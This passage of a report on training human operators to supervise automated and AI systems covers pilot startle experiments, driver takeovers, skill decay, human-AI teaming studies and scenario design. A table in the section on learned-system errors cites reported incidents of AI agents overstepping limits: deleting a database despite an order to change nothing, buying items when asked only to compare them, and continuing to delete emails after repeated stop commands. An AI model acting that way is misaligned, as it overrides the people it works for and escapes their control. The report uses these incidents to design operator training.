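| Pilots who met the criterion (of 20) | Stall expected | Stall unexpected |
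|---|---|---|
| Disconnected the automatic throttle early | 11 | 6 |
| Began the recovery by lowering the nose | 16 | 6 |
| Lowered the nose enough and did not raise it too soon | 10 | 5 |
| Used the trim to help keep the nose down | 9 | 3 |

The average response time rose from 2.0 to 4.1 seconds, although part of the increase was probably due to pilots looking away at the sickness scale. All the pilots recovered without a dramatic loss of altitude. The experiment shows that a pilot can perform a step in an announced exercise and omit it minutes later. It does not show how surprise affects people who know the procedure thoroughly, because the practice had been short and some pilots missed steps even when they expected the stall.

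Landman's team then tested whether less predictable practice would help, in an experiment also described by Inside Science. Twenty airline pilots flew a simulated twin-propeller light aircraft, a type largely unfamiliar to them. Each pilot practised 14 short runs with an engine or rudder failure, about 30 minutes in total. Ten pilots knew what would fail and practised one kind of failure repeatedly before moving to the next. For the other ten, the kinds of failure alternated, and the timing, wind and affected side varied. These pilots learned what had failed only after the first run of each pair.

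In the final test, one engine lost much of its power during take-off and the rudder later lost most of its effect. At low speed, the remaining controls could not counter the uneven thrust. To land safely, pilots had to keep their speed up or use little power, which neither group had practised. Nine of the ten pilots with varied practice landed on the runway, compared with two of the ten with predictable practice. Four pilots in the predictable group lost control in the air.

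The groups did not differ significantly in another surprise test, in which the airspeed indicator gave false readings. Varied practice apparently taught pilots how uneven thrust affects an aircraft rather than a general ability to cope with surprise. The groups were small, and because they took the test soon after practising, the study did not measure how long the benefit lasts. Three pilots in the varied group briefly lost control of the aircraft's roll during practice, which may have taught them something extra, but the difference in landings remained significant without them.

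This result may explain why, in the study by Casner and colleagues, pilots whose airline training at least sometimes included puzzling instrument readings handled the three instrument failures no better than the other pilots. Casner and colleagues suggest that these pilots may have practised only a few familiar failures.

Pilots can also learn a short routine for regaining composure before they try to solve a problem. It usually involves controlled breathing, then a deliberate effort to work out what is happening. Such routines have improved decisions in simulators, according to *Airline Pilots’ Perceived Operational Benefit of a Startle and Surprise Management Method*, but informal comments suggest that pilots don't use the full routine during real flights. Landman told Inside Science that training is never as surprising as an emergency in the air, though it still lets pilots practise changing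 how they interpret a situation.

### Taking over, step by step

Suppose that a car's automatic steering stops in a sharp bend while its speed control continues. A successful takeover has five steps:

1. Notice. The driver hears an alert or sees the car drifting.
2. Orient. The driver finds out which functions have stopped, where the road goes and where the other vehicles are.
3. Decide. The driver chooses whether to steer through the bend, slow down or stop.
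4. Act. The driver takes the wheel and switches off any automation that would work against the manoeuvre.
5. Stabilise. The driver checks that the car is in its lane at a safe speed, and only then considers returning control to the automation.

In an emergency, operators may have to act before they fully understand the problem. For example, the stall procedure in Landman and colleagues' experiment starts with disconnecting the autopilot and automatic throttle, whatever caused the stall. Stabilising is easy to neglect because the danger seems to have passed, and many of the seafarers Chan studied did neglect it.

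Extra time helps people orient themselves. In a simulator experiment, 16 drivers took over control with either 5 or 50 seconds' notice. With the longer notice, they controlled their speed and distance better during the following minute and understood the situation more accurately.

The RAC Foundation's *Driver training for future automated vehicles* (2020) examines training for drivers of cars with level 3 automation, which lets them stop watching the road in some conditions but requires them to take over when the car signals. Emily Shaw and colleagues at the University of Nottingham taught one group of experienced drivers a routine called CHAT, for "check, assess, takeover", as part of a behavioural course. Another group read an operating manual. In the simulator, the drivers who took the course behaved in a more measured way and better understood what the car could and could not do, according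 to UKROEd's *More – not less – training needed for semi-autonomous vehicles*. The course included more than the routine, so the comparison cannot show how much CHAT contributed.

*Impact of training and in-vehicle task performance on manual control recovery* describes a larger simulator experiment, with 113 participants. Some received simple training, while others were taught the logic of the automation and practised specific manoeuvres. Explanation and practice together improved how well people worked with the car, which supports the combination that Bowers and colleagues recommended but did not test.

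Drivers can avoid some takeovers by leaving the automation off in unsuitable conditions. *Training for the safe activation of Automated Vehicles matters* (Merriman, Revell and Plant, 2023) tested training for this decision with 45 drivers in three groups of 15. One group received no training and another read an owner's manual. The third group learned a sequence of steps for activating the automation and watched 20 video clips of road scenes, 17 of which showed conditions the automation could not handle. After each clip, these drivers answered questions and received the correct answers.

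All 45 drivers then faced safe and unsafe conditions in a simulator. Those who had read the manual or taken the course made better decisions than those with no training. The two trained groups performed about equally well, but the course group did so with less effort and time pressure, and had a more complete mental model of when to use the automation. Merriman and colleagues argue that the lower effort matters because drivers must decide while controlling a car in traffic.

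These experiments are only a limited guide to takeovers in everyday use. Venturer's *Literature Review of Handover Issues* found that participants in earlier research typically spent no more than 90 minutes in a simulator and took over only once, near the end. Someone who has used a system for a year without incident may respond differently. Training based on a car's takeover requests also leaves out the hardest kind of takeover, in which the automation is wrong but gives no alert.

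### Losing manual and diagnostic skill

An operator who takes over needs the skill to do the work, and Bainbridge warned that automation would erode that skill. Evidence from aviation suggests that physical skills last longer than mental ones. Casner and colleagues describe a 1971 experiment by Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer, who trained pilots until they were proficient and tested them again after four months without flying. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls well, but they had become significantly worse at recalling procedures, keeping track of their position and recognising abnormal situations.

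Airline pilots fly often, but automation does much of the flying. The 16 pilots in Casner and colleagues' experiment averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, and all had considerable training in flying from basic instruments. Only two practised at least sometimes with all the automatic aids switched off, yet the pilots' manual control was mostly sound. They had more trouble in the busy minutes after an abandoned landing, when they missed 14 of 64 assigned speeds by more than 10 knots while flying by hand.

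Navigation without the flight management computer was much worse. None of the pilots practised it, and only one completed the exercise without a significant error. Seven misjudged the point at which to abandon the landing, six then flew the wrong heading, and three descended below the permitted minimum altitude. They could still operate the older navigation equipment. Most of the serious errors came from failing to consult the chart, work out where the aircraft was and decide what had to happen next.

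Casner told Inside Science that physical flying skills are like tying shoes, which people can do without thinking once they have learned it well, whereas navigation and diagnosis require pilots to stop and think about the situation.

Pilots whose thoughts wandered more made more navigation errors, with a correlation of 0.56. Mind wandering was more strongly correlated, at 0.76, with repeated stall warnings during the airspeed failure. Casner and colleagues suspect that pilots who stop following the automation's work lose the skills it replaces. However, they tested each pilot only once, so they could not measure any decline in skill. Pilots with weaker navigation skills may also find it harder to keep their minds on the flight.

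Casner and colleagues recommend at least some additional flying from basic instruments and more frequent practice in navigation and diagnosis, but do not say how many hours. Following a computer's steering cues by hand is probably not enough to keep instrument skills sharp. For mental skills, exercises on an ordinary computer may be effective, which would make frequent practice cheaper.

Total flying hours cannot show whether a pilot has practised enough, because a pilot can fly every week without ever navigating unaided. Employers could instead record when each person last performed each important task without help. For the grid operator, that would include diagnosing an overload without the AI assistant and switching by hand. How often people need to practise will depend on the task, and employers can find out by testing them after different periods without practice.

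### Can training make people reliable monitors?

The evidence largely supports the view that no training makes people reliable at noticing rare events. Casner and colleagues question whether people can become better at monitoring automated systems that seldom fail. Practice with missed faults helped in the Berlin experiments, but these tested people for 100 minutes, not for months of normal operation.

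Even an operator who pays perfect attention during each check may notice a fault too late. Suppose a fault begins at a random moment, gives no alarm and causes irreversible damage after two minutes. An operator who checks every ten minutes and never misses a visible fault has a one-in-five chance of catching it in time. To catch every such fault, the operator would have to check at least every two minutes, or 240 times in an eight-hour shift. Almost all of these checks would find nothing, and attention drifts under those conditions.

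Training is more useful for tasks with a clear beginning, such as checking a plan before carrying it out, confirming a mode change or responding to an alarm. Regular periods of manual work may also help, since they maintain skill. Casner and colleagues found that pilots' thoughts wandered less when they flew by hand, but they did not test whether periods of manual work make people more attentive after the automation resumes.

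Designers have to provide an independent alarm, or a system that moves to a safe state by itself, for silent faults that develop faster than anyone can realistically check for them. If they can do neither, the organisation should not count the operator as a safeguard against those faults.

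## Training people and AI systems to work as a team

An operator can understand an AI system well and still coordinate badly with it. Coordination depends on who does which part of the work and on whether information arrives when someone needs it. It also involves colleagues, since many control rooms and cockpits have more than one person who could check the system.

Suppose that the grid operator is working through a storm with a colleague and the AI assistant. Five tasks call for more than knowing how the assistant behaves:

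- **Dividing the work.** The assistant compares switching plans while the operator handles the damaged part of the grid and the colleague talks to repair crews.
- **Directing the system.** The operator tells the assistant to leave a line out of its plans because a crew is working on it.
- **Exchanging information in time.** The colleague enters the news that a repair is finished before the assistant calculates its next plan.
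- **Questioning the output.** The operator asks for the reading behind a recommendation, or for a second plan.
- **Agreeing who checks.** The operator and the colleague settle in advance which of them verifies each switching action.

The surveillance game that Bowers and colleagues studied depended mainly on the first two, and the checking routine described earlier covers much of the fourth.

Madison, McDowell and colleagues (2025) describe two briefings that US Army commanders hold before an operation to check that subordinates have understood their instructions. In a confirmation briefing, subordinates restate the mission and the commander's intent. In a back briefing, they explain in detail how they will carry it out. Operators could similarly ask an AI system for its plan before authorising it to act. The plan is better evidence of understanding than a restatement, because a language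 model can repeat an instruction correctly and then fail to follow it. If there had been enough time, this step might have shown the Patriot tactical director what the order to ready the launchers would do.

### What the National Academies found missing

Researchers know a good deal about training human teams. In the US National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), an expert committee reviewed this work and found no training resources explicitly devoted to teams that include AI. It described three established methods:

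- Procedural training has a team repeat standard responses. Organisations often use it where departing from the procedure could be disastrous.
- Cross-training teaches each member the duties of the others.
- Perturbation training deliberately disrupts a task so that the team has to adapt.

The committee did not assume that any of these would work with an AI system. A person in a human-AI team has to learn their own role, how the AI system behaves, and how to interact with it and with the other people. The committee named ten research gaps, including how to teach all this without overwhelming the trainee, and when to train for standard responses and when for variety. It also wanted teams to practise with both accurate and inaccurate AI, and trainers to keep reassessing their courses as the systems change.

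Some gaps concerned the AI systems themselves. The committee distinguished taskwork, which is knowledge of the job, from teamwork, which is knowledge of how to work together. It judged that AI systems did not understand basic teamwork concepts, and recommended concentrating on taskwork until they did. It also considered the systems' limited natural language an obstacle to team training. Language models have since reduced that obstacle, but a system that writes fluently may still send a warning too late or to the wrong person.

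### Coordination training and trust training

In *The Impact of Training on Human–Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration*, Johnson, Demir and colleagues (2021) compared two kinds of training for working with an autonomous teammate. Thirty teams flew a simulated drone and photographed targets on the ground. In each team, two participants worked as navigator and photographer, with a pilot they believed was a computer program with limited language. The pilot was actually a researcher in another room who followed a script and communicated by text. The experiment therefore tested how people respond to a teammate they believe is a program, not how well any real AI system works in a team.

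For each photograph, the navigator sent the pilot the target and the route restrictions. The pilot and photographer then agreed on a speed and altitude that suited the camera settings. Finally, the photographer told the others whether the picture was good.

All the teams saw a 30-minute slideshow and flew a 40-minute practice mission, in one of three versions with ten teams each:

- **Control training** taught the controls, the roles and the basic exchange of information.
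- **Coordination training** also taught participants what information their teammates had, and encouraged them to share what was essential. During practice, the pilot waited only 20 seconds before sending or requesting information, compared with 60 seconds in the other versions.
- **Trust-calibration training** added a warning that the pilot was still in development, made mistakes and required persistence. During practice, the pilot was slow to respond, and a researcher prompted participants to send their message again.

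The teams then flew five 40-minute missions, with failures in the last four. In some failures the pilot misunderstood messages or applied the wrong settings. In others the equipment failed, for example when the photographer's screen lost its flight data.

| Compared with control training | Coordination training | Trust-calibration training |
|---|---|---|
| Information offered, relative to requests | More | No significant difference |
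| Efficiency in photographing targets | Higher | No significant difference |
| Pilot failures overcome | More | No improvement |
| Equipment failures overcome | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Agreement with "I trusted the pilot" after the last mission | No significant difference | Higher |

The first row uses the anticipation ratio, which is the number of times team members offer information divided by the number of times they request it. A team that offers information 60 times and requests it 40 times has a ratio of 1.5. A high ratio suggests that people anticipate what their teammates need, but it doesn't show that every message was useful.

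The pilot's prompt messages during one practice mission apparently changed how the whole team communicated for hours afterwards. Johnson and colleagues call this entrainment, meaning that teammates come to match one another's timing. Earlier research with the same simulator had found that an artificial pilot that communicated poorly led its human teammates to share less information too.

Coordination training helped with pilot failures, but trust training helped with neither pilot failures nor equipment failures. The researchers had expected coordination training to help with equipment failures and trust training to help with pilot failures. When a pilot misunderstood a message, teams that were used to offering information may have been quicker to send the correct information again.

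Trust training kept people's trust from falling as the pilot failed, but the benefit is doubtful. A longer questionnaire on the pilot's ability, integrity and benevolence showed no significant difference between the groups, and people whose trust stays stable may still not rely on the pilot appropriately. Participants could not fly the drone themselves, so they had to keep working with the pilot or give up, whereas an operator who can take over needs to know when to stop repeating an instruction. In one staged failure, a cyberattack, the pilot flew towards an enemy location while reporting that it was on course. Sending the pilot more messages would not have solved this, so the team had to alert someone outside the team.

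The experiment had only ten teams in each group, so it could have missed useful effects. It also did not show that coordination training was better than trust training in every respect, since these two groups did not differ significantly in how efficiently they photographed targets.

Another research gap the committee identified was whether an AI system could coach a team. In *Socratic*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) built a system that coaches pairs working on simulated tasks. It learns from recordings of earlier teams, infers what each person is trying to do, and suggests a pause when their plans seem to conflict. In a randomised trial, it improved team performance with few interruptions. Because the system advises people during the task, this result does not show that they coordinate better after the coaching stops.

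### Practising with disrupted routines

Coordination training may have failed to help with equipment failures because teams practised only the usual exchange of information. When the photographer could no longer send messages to the pilot, the team had to route them through the navigator, which they had not practised.

Perturbation training is meant to develop this flexibility. Gorman, Cooke and Amazeen (2010), in *Training adaptive teams*, compared it with cross-training and procedural training in 26 human teams, which flew nine missions with a simulated uncrewed aircraft. Trainers constrained how members of the perturbation teams could interact, so they had to find new ways to coordinate while learning the task. According to ASU News' *Article on training adaptive teams earns professors, postdoc national recognition*, these teams significantly outperformed the others in two of the three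 missions that tested how well teams adapted to new situations. Cooke found this somewhat surprising, because cross-training is so common that many people assume it produces the most adaptable teams.

The result is consistent with Landman's finding that varied practice prepared pilots better for an unfamiliar combination of failures. However, the result comes from teams without an AI member, and the advantage did not appear in every test. The National Academies committee suggested that perturbation training might help teams cope with AI failures, but listed this as a question for research.

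For the grid team, an instructor could block the assistant's access to repair reports halfway through an exercise. The colleague would have to notice that the assistant's plans were out of date and pass the reports to the operator by another route. In the next exercise, the instructor could remove the colleague instead. The team should learn its standard procedures first, since trainees who are still learning which switch to use may gain little from an exercise that cuts their communications. The team should follow some procedures during every disruption, such as confirming that nobody is working on a line before switching it on.

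### How air traffic controllers adjust their trust

Team members also learn about their tools from one another at work. In *Trustworthy AI*, Procter and Rouncefield (2025) studied this in UK air traffic control as part of Project Bluebird, which is developing AI agents to manage aircraft. They observed controllers in two operations rooms and trainees in simulators, and held discussions with 12 controllers and with instructors at a national training college. The controllers were using existing tools, including software that warns of possible conflicts between aircraft, not the new agents.

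Controllers' trust in these tools was high in some situations and low in others, and it shifted with experience. One recalled a tool that flagged many possible conflicts when an aircraft was due to climb. At least half were never real, and the controller had to become good at weeding them out. Another considered a tool right about 90% of the time but had learned to be cautious in situations where it had misled them before. Procter and Rouncefield call such patterns trust contours, by analogy with the lines on a map.

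Controllers share much of this knowledge. In the UK they work in watches, groups that follow the same shift pattern, and members of a watch exchange tips and observe how colleagues use the tools. Different watches use the same equipment in somewhat different ways. Trust between controllers also matters, because when an aircraft passes between two controllers' sectors, both must agree on its heading and level, and each relies on the other to keep to the agreement.

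Procter and Rouncefield conclude that an AI tool need not be perfect to be useful, as long as controllers can recognise when to rely on it and know what to do when they can't. They recommend training controllers in the strengths and weaknesses of AI agents, and giving them explanations that let them connect an agent's behaviour with the circumstances that produce it. They consider informal sharing just as important as formal training.

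The study is good evidence of how controllers come to trust a tool, but not that their trust is accurate, because it did not compare their beliefs with the tools' error rates. A controller who dismisses an alert and then moves the aircraft for another reason may never learn whether the alert was right. Controllers on the same watch can also pass on mistaken tips as easily as sound ones.

Operators have no shared experience of a new agent on its first day, so employers could let whole watches practise with it in a simulator and compare what they notice. Developers could test the resulting tips against recorded cases, and again after each update, and instructors could teach the ones that pass. The study supports giving operators a chance to compare observations, but it did not test a programme like this.

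### Does a second person catch the errors?

Organisations often count on a colleague to notice what an operator misses. *Automation*, a report by Skitka for NASA, describes an experiment on whether this works with classic automation. Of the 144 students who took part, 48 worked alone and the rest worked in pairs. They kept a simulated aircraft on target, watched gauges and reported when they passed points on a map. An automated aid announced most events but missed six and gave six wrong instructions. All participants knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always right.

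Participants made an average of 1.85 omission errors and 3.25 commission errors, each out of a possible six. Having a second person made no significant difference to either type of error.

The first figure means they missed about 31% of the unannounced events. If two people each missed 31% independently, both would miss the same event only about 10% of the time. The pairs missed far more than that, so their failures were probably not independent. Both people saw the same display and used the same aid, and each may have relied on the other to watch. Skitka cites earlier research in which people in groups of three made more than twice as many errors on a visual monitoring task as they did alone.

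As Skitka and colleagues also reported in 2000, training reduced only commission errors:

| What participants learned about the aid's instructions | Average commission errors (of 6) |
|---|---|
| They could check them | 3.84 |
| They must check them | 3.31 |
| They must check them, and people tend to rely on such aids too much | 2.59 |

The last group made significantly fewer commission errors than either of the others, but still followed about 43% of the wrong instructions. Displaying the word "Verify" with each instruction had no effect.

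The students were not a trained crew. Only the first person could respond to events, while the second had 75 multiplication problems to solve, which stood in for a copilot's other duties. Professional pilots also learn crew resource management, which airlines adopted after accidents attributed to their crews. Shively, Lachter and colleagues write that it teaches pilots to draw on the knowledge and opinions of everyone available. Even so, Skitka reports that automation bias persisted among pilots who worked in pairs in a related NASA simulation, though no pilots worked alone in it, so it cannot show whether the second pilot helped.

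More important for training, both members of each pair in the student experiment were responsible for monitoring everything, and nobody tested whether pairs do better when they divide the checks. The operator could read the assistant's recommendation while the colleague, without seeing it, works out from the line currents what is wrong. They would then compare answers before anyone touched a switch. This would make the second opinion more independent, but it takes time and needs testing. Until an organisation has tested its own crews in this way, it should not assume that a second person makes the work safer.

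### Teammate or tool?

Researchers disagree about how to describe AI systems to the people who work with them. Chen, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming*, write that as AI advances, machines must act as "effective teammates rather than mere tools". Describing an AI system as a teammate draws attention to things manuals tend to omit, such as who needs which information and when, and lets trainers use decades of research on human teams. The drone experiment gives this view some support, because how the pilot communicated affected the people around it.

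The main objection is that people who hear "teammate" expect too much. The National Academies committee cites research by Zhang and colleagues in which people often wanted autonomous teammates to be at least as good as human ones, although the systems could not do many basic things that teamwork requires. *Improving Teamwork Competencies in Human-Machine Teams* (Stowers, Brady and colleagues, 2021) likewise describes technological gaps that keep machines from fully acquiring the skills of a good team member. The committee also judged that developers unfamiliar with research on teams too often presume to know what makes an AI system a good teammate.

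A human colleague who notices smoke will mention it, even if watching for smoke is not part of the job. The grid assistant will report only what its developers designed or trained it to report. An operator who thinks of it as a colleague may assume that nothing is wrong when it reports nothing, which is how omission errors happen. Calling the assistant a colleague can also blur responsibility, since only a person can be held accountable for a decision.

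In *Flight rules for clinical AI*, Ong, Merle and colleagues (2026) propose a compromise for medicine in which the AI system is a "digital copilot" and the clinician is the "pilot-in-command", who remains accountable for the overall judgement. They add that developers and organisations must share responsibility for safety. These terms are clearer about authority than "teammate", but "copilot" also implies a lot of competence, since a human copilot has passed the same kind of training as the captain and can land the aircraft alone.

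Neither side has shown that its preferred word, "teammate" or "tool", leads to safer work. Chen and colleagues wrote a survey, and Ong and colleagues wrote an opinion article. In the drone experiment, all three groups heard that the pilot was a "synthetic teammate", so the results can't show whether the label made a difference. In a direct test, researchers would give two groups the same system and the same practice, call the system a teammate for one group and a tool for the other, and count how often each group overlooked the system's errors.

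In the meantime, instructors can use methods from team training without asking trainees to think of the system as a colleague. They can teach when to send it information, what it will never report unless asked, and who is accountable for the result. They can also teach a rule that Ong and colleagues take from aviation, where pilots who no longer understand what the automation is doing reduce it step by step, or switch it off, until they understand it again.

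## Designing scenarios and a training programme

Before blocking the assistant's access to repair reports to disrupt a grid team, an instructor has to decide which skill the team should practise, what the team will be able to see and what would count as a good response. Without these decisions, a realistic exercise may never call for the skill that trainees lack. *Enhancing Fire Control Decision-Making with the Patriot Cognitive Skills Trainer* (Graves, Blankenbeckler and Stallings, 2017) describes this problem in Patriot training more than a decade after the 2003 shoot-downs. Crews fought three or four simulated air battles a day, but mostly followed procedures. Apart from setting priorities, they faced a real decision only once or twice a day.

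### Building a scenario

Many trainers use an event-based approach, in which each planned event gives the trainee a chance to show a particular skill. It has seven steps:

1. Analyse the operator's decisions. Experienced operators can describe occasions when following a procedure was not enough. Graves and colleagues asked 26 Patriot experts and identified nine such situations, including a misclassified track and a friendly aircraft whose track merges with an enemy's.
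2. Choose a skill that an observer can see. "Compares the reading with a second source before switching" is more useful than "stays alert". Salas and Rosen, writing about medical teams, likewise recommend tightly defined objectives for each scenario.
3. Choose a system behaviour that demands the skill. If trainees can succeed without the skill, they are not practising it.
4. Plant a trigger and cues. The trigger starts the problem, and the cues are the evidence from which a trainee could recognise it. At least one cue should come from a source other than the system.
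5. Fix the expected responses before anyone takes part. Designers list every acceptable action and the latest time for it.
6. Run the scenario, first with an experienced operator who has not seen it. The instructor needs a plan for trainees who miss the cues and for those who solve the problem early.
7. Debrief. The trainee explains what they noticed and why they acted, and the instructor compares this account with the recording.

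A new system has no experienced operators to interview, so designers can list every exchange of information between person and machine and ask how each could fail. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (2025) applies this method to an aid that recommends a landing order to air traffic controllers. For example, the recommended order might keep changing, or the controller might not understand it.

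### Where the failures come from

Designers also need realistic system failures for the third step. Two classifications, both developed mainly from classic automation, can supply them. Skraaning and Jamieson (2023) sorted failures by their visible symptoms and proposed using the categories to design training scenarios. *Framing Automation and Human Error* (van Paassen, Landman and colleagues, 2024) summarises the categories as isolated component failures, failures in how parts of the automation interact, and breakdowns between the automation and its users. Skraaning and Jamieson treat slips by people and organisations separately.

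Van Paassen and colleagues sort failures by mechanism instead:

| Mechanism | Real case | Possible event for the grid operator |
|---|---|---|
| Basic: a sensor, data link or other part fails | On Qantas flight 72 in 2008, the electronics sent some data under the wrong label | A current reading freezes |
| Design-induced: the system works as built, in a situation its designers did not foresee | On a Boeing 737 MAX that lost cabin pressure, the cockpit door opened automatically and blocked a lavatory door | The assistant recommends switching on a line near a wildfire |
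| Coordination: people cannot see, understand or control what the system does | Some cars brake for no apparent reason, and drivers have no quick way to override them | The assistant changes mode without an alert |
| Systemic: several functions interact badly | On a Turkish Airlines flight in 2009, the automatic throttle cut the power as if for landing while the autopilot held the flight path, and the aircraft stalled | One faulty measurement feeds both the assistant and the alarms, so they agree |

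A designer can use the symptoms to decide what the trainee should see first and the mechanism to work out what else has to happen. Boeing's simulator test of MCAS, for example, reproduced the symptom without the failed sensor. According to van Paassen and colleagues, the sensor's false reading also lowered the altitude shown on the captain's display by more than 200 feet and the speed by 13 knots. A designer who had started from the failed sensor would have had to include these effects and the alarms that came with them.

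Neither classification comes with evidence that scenarios based on it train people better. Van Paassen and colleagues expected theirs to help designers of automation, so using it for training goes beyond the use they had in mind. Cooke, in *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems*, objects to treating human slips separately, because they may result from the system's design or from training that has not kept up with updates to the system. A scenario may not need a fault. *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024) points out that automation can perform as designed and still contribute to an accident if its display does not make its behaviour clear.

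### Adding the errors of learned systems

For learned systems, designers can add the errors described earlier, such as confident mistakes on unfamiliar inputs and different answers to nearly identical cases. Reports of real incidents provide more. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, sorted 695 publicly reported incidents into 12 kinds of failure between people and AI systems that act for them. Several suggest events for a control room:

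| Reported incident | Possible event for the grid operator |
|---|---|
| A coding agent deleted a company's database despite an explicit order to change nothing | The assistant's plan uses a line that the operator has excluded |
| An agent asked to find cheap eggs bought them | The operator asks for a comparison of two plans, and the assistant starts to carry one out |
| An agent went on deleting emails after repeated commands to stop | Cancelling a plan has no effect, so the operator has to use a separate control |
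| An agent deleted a database and its backups in about nine seconds | The assistant will finish too quickly for anyone to intervene, so the operator has to check the plan before authorising it |

Most of the 695 incidents involved consumer or office software, and the collection includes only failures that someone reported. Scenario designers can use it to choose which failures to stage, but not to estimate how often such failures would occur on a power grid.

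People may also respond differently when they think the failing system is intelligent. Cooke describes an experiment with a simulated drone in which teams worked around a failed display by sharing the missing information. When a supposedly autonomous teammate failed, they could overcome the problem only by repeating their request, and many gave up. Some participants assumed they were at fault because they thought the AI should know better. Practice with failed instruments may therefore not prepare people for a failing AI system, so a course should include both.

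A course also needs sound recommendations that look like mistakes. For example, the grid assistant might recommend disconnecting a healthy line, which can redirect current away from an overloaded one. The operator can confirm the effect in a simulation before acting.

### A worked example: the closed airspace

In this invented scenario, an air traffic controller works with a machine-learning aid that predicts conflicts between aircraft and recommends how to resolve them. At their altitude, the aircraft must stay at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. The aid loads airspace data every 30 minutes, so its advice doesn't account for airspace closures since the last load. In van Paassen and colleagues' terms, this is a coordination failure, because the controller and the aid are using different information. The controller practises comparing a recommended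 route with the current map before passing it to a pilot.

| Time | Event | Cues for the trainee |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | The exercise starts with ordinary traffic | The aid's panel shows that its airspace data date from 09:50 |
| 10:06 | The supervisor closes Area K to all aircraft below 45,000 feet | A spoken message, and a red outline on the radar map |
| 10:08 | A neighbouring controller calls about another flight | None, because the call is a distraction |
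| 10:10 | The aid predicts that two aircraft at 35,000 feet will pass less than 2 nautical miles apart in eight minutes. It recommends turning one of them 15 degrees right, with 96% confidence | The recommended route crosses the red outline, and the panel still shows 09:50 |
| 10:12 | If the trainee has ordered the turn, the supervisor asks whether any flight is heading for Area K | The question itself, while there is still time to turn the aircraft away |
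| 10:14 | An aircraft that turned at 10:10 would now enter Area K | The aircraft's position on the map |
| 10:18 | The supervisor reopens Area K | A spoken message, and the outline disappears |
| 10:20 | The aid loads new data | The panel shows 10:20 |
| 10:24 | The aid recommends a route through Area K for a third aircraft | The map shows no closure, and the aid's data are current |

The 96% is the aid's estimate of how likely the turn is to keep the two aircraft apart. It may be accurate, but it does not measure whether the airspace is open. The recommendation at 10:24 is sound, but trainees who have decided never to trust the aid near Area K will reject it. Trainees who check the map and the time of the data can accept it.

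The trainee can resolve the first conflict by moving either aircraft up or down by at least 1,000 feet, or by choosing a turn that avoids both the other aircraft and Area K. Otherwise, the aircraft would come too close at about 10:17:30. If a change of height takes two minutes, including the pilot's reply, the trainee must decide by about 10:15. The designer sets the limit at 10:14 to leave a margin.

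Trainees say their checks aloud, and the instructor awards one point for each of these actions:

- The trainee acknowledges the closure.
- Before giving an instruction, the trainee compares the recommended route with the map.
- The trainee gives an acceptable instruction by 10:14.
- The trainee tells the supervisor that the aid's advice does not take the closure into account.
- The trainee checks the recommendation at 10:24 and accepts it.

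Anyone who lets an aircraft enter the closed area or lets two aircraft come too close has to practise again with a different version, whatever their total score. Awarding the points separately also helps to show when a controller succeeded by luck. A controller who always prefers height changes could resolve the conflict without noticing that the recommended turn was unsafe, and would earn the third point but not the second.

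In the debrief, the instructor could ask:

- What information did you think the aid was using at 10:10?
- When did you first doubt the recommendation, and what made you doubt it?
- What did the 96% refer to?
- Which check would have exposed the problem fastest?
- Why did you accept or reject the recommendation at 10:24?

The instructor then replays the exercise from 10:06 and explains how often such a mismatch occurs in real operations. In the next version, the closure could affect a range of heights instead of an area, so trainees cannot succeed just by looking for a red outline.

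### The Patriot Cognitive Skills Trainer

Graves and colleagues used their nine situations to build the Patriot Cognitive Skills Trainer, a set of five computer-based modules for new crew members. Trainees defend US forces in a fictional war in the southeastern United States. They see a sequence of still radar images, with the relevant data collected on one page under the headings mission, enemy, terrain and weather, troops, and time. At each decision point, they choose or rank possible actions and select the factors that influenced their decision. The program scores both by how closely they match the answers that a panel of four Patriot experts agreed on.

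The modules become harder and offer less help. In the first, trainees hear an expert's reasoning after each decision. In the second, those who score low can reconsider their decisions. In the last three, trainees make several decisions before receiving direct feedback, and poor choices lead to worse situations, so they have to work out for themselves what went wrong.

Twenty soldiers tested the trainer, spending an average of two hours and 13 minutes on it. No commissioned officers took part, although lieutenants often make the firing decisions. The average score was 76% in the first module, 64% in the second and between 42% and 53% in the last three. The problems became harder, so the lower scores do not mean that the soldiers got worse, and the scores cannot show whether they learned anything.

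The soldiers did believe they had improved. Their ratings of their own understanding rose significantly in six of 11 areas, with the largest increase in setting task priorities, from 3.9 to 4.9 on a scale from 0 to 7. But they gave both the "before" and "after" ratings when the training was over, which makes it easy to overstate progress. The increase was not significant for dealing with misclassified tracks, the problem behind the Tornado incident.

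The trial had no comparison group and did not test the soldiers on new problems or follow them back to work. Graves and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot say whether decisions in real operations improved. Soldiers in the trial found the exercises challenging and mostly realistic, and the method for building them is well documented.

It also showed a problem with using expert agreement as the answer key. Some soldiers disputed the experts' reasoning, and two became visibly frustrated, particularly over how urgently to treat a swarm of attack drones. Others had followed their own unit's procedures, which differed from the general doctrine the experts had used. Four experts can agree on an answer that is wrong, or that is right only under certain rules. Graves and colleagues therefore recommend spreading the modules over several sessions and discussing the disagreements with an instructor.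 Two warrant officers who worked through the modules together had useful discussions like this without being asked.

### What airlines offer as a model

Airlines have decades of experience with scenario-based training. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, first issued guidance on line-oriented flight training in 1978. *AC 120-35B*, an older FAA circular, describes how a complete crew flies representative parts of an ordinary flight in a simulator and deals with normal, abnormal and emergency situations. The crew has to notice a problem while doing its usual work, which an isolated drill does not require.

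The FAA's *LOS Process Guide* recommends that scenario designers combine technical problems with teamwork and match the difficulty of each event to the behaviour they want to trigger. In the airspace example, the phone call at 10:08 should make the closure easier to forget but still possible to remember. The FAA's *Flightcrew Member Line-Operational Simulations* (2015) distinguishes training flights, in which crews can experiment and make mistakes, from evaluation flights, in which they demonstrate their skill.

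OPSGROUP's *Expect the Unexpected* describes the older approach to airline training, in which pilots periodically repeated a list of manoeuvres, such as an engine failure during take-off, based on events in early jets. Those who flew the manoeuvres within the limits were officially competent. Evidence-based training instead uses data from current operations to select the events pilots practise, and develops general skills such as decision-making and workload management. An employer introducing an AI system could similarly choose scenarios from records of overrides, near misses and disagreements between operators and the system. These records leave out errors that nobody noticed, so the employer would also need to compare the system's past advice with what turned out to be correct.

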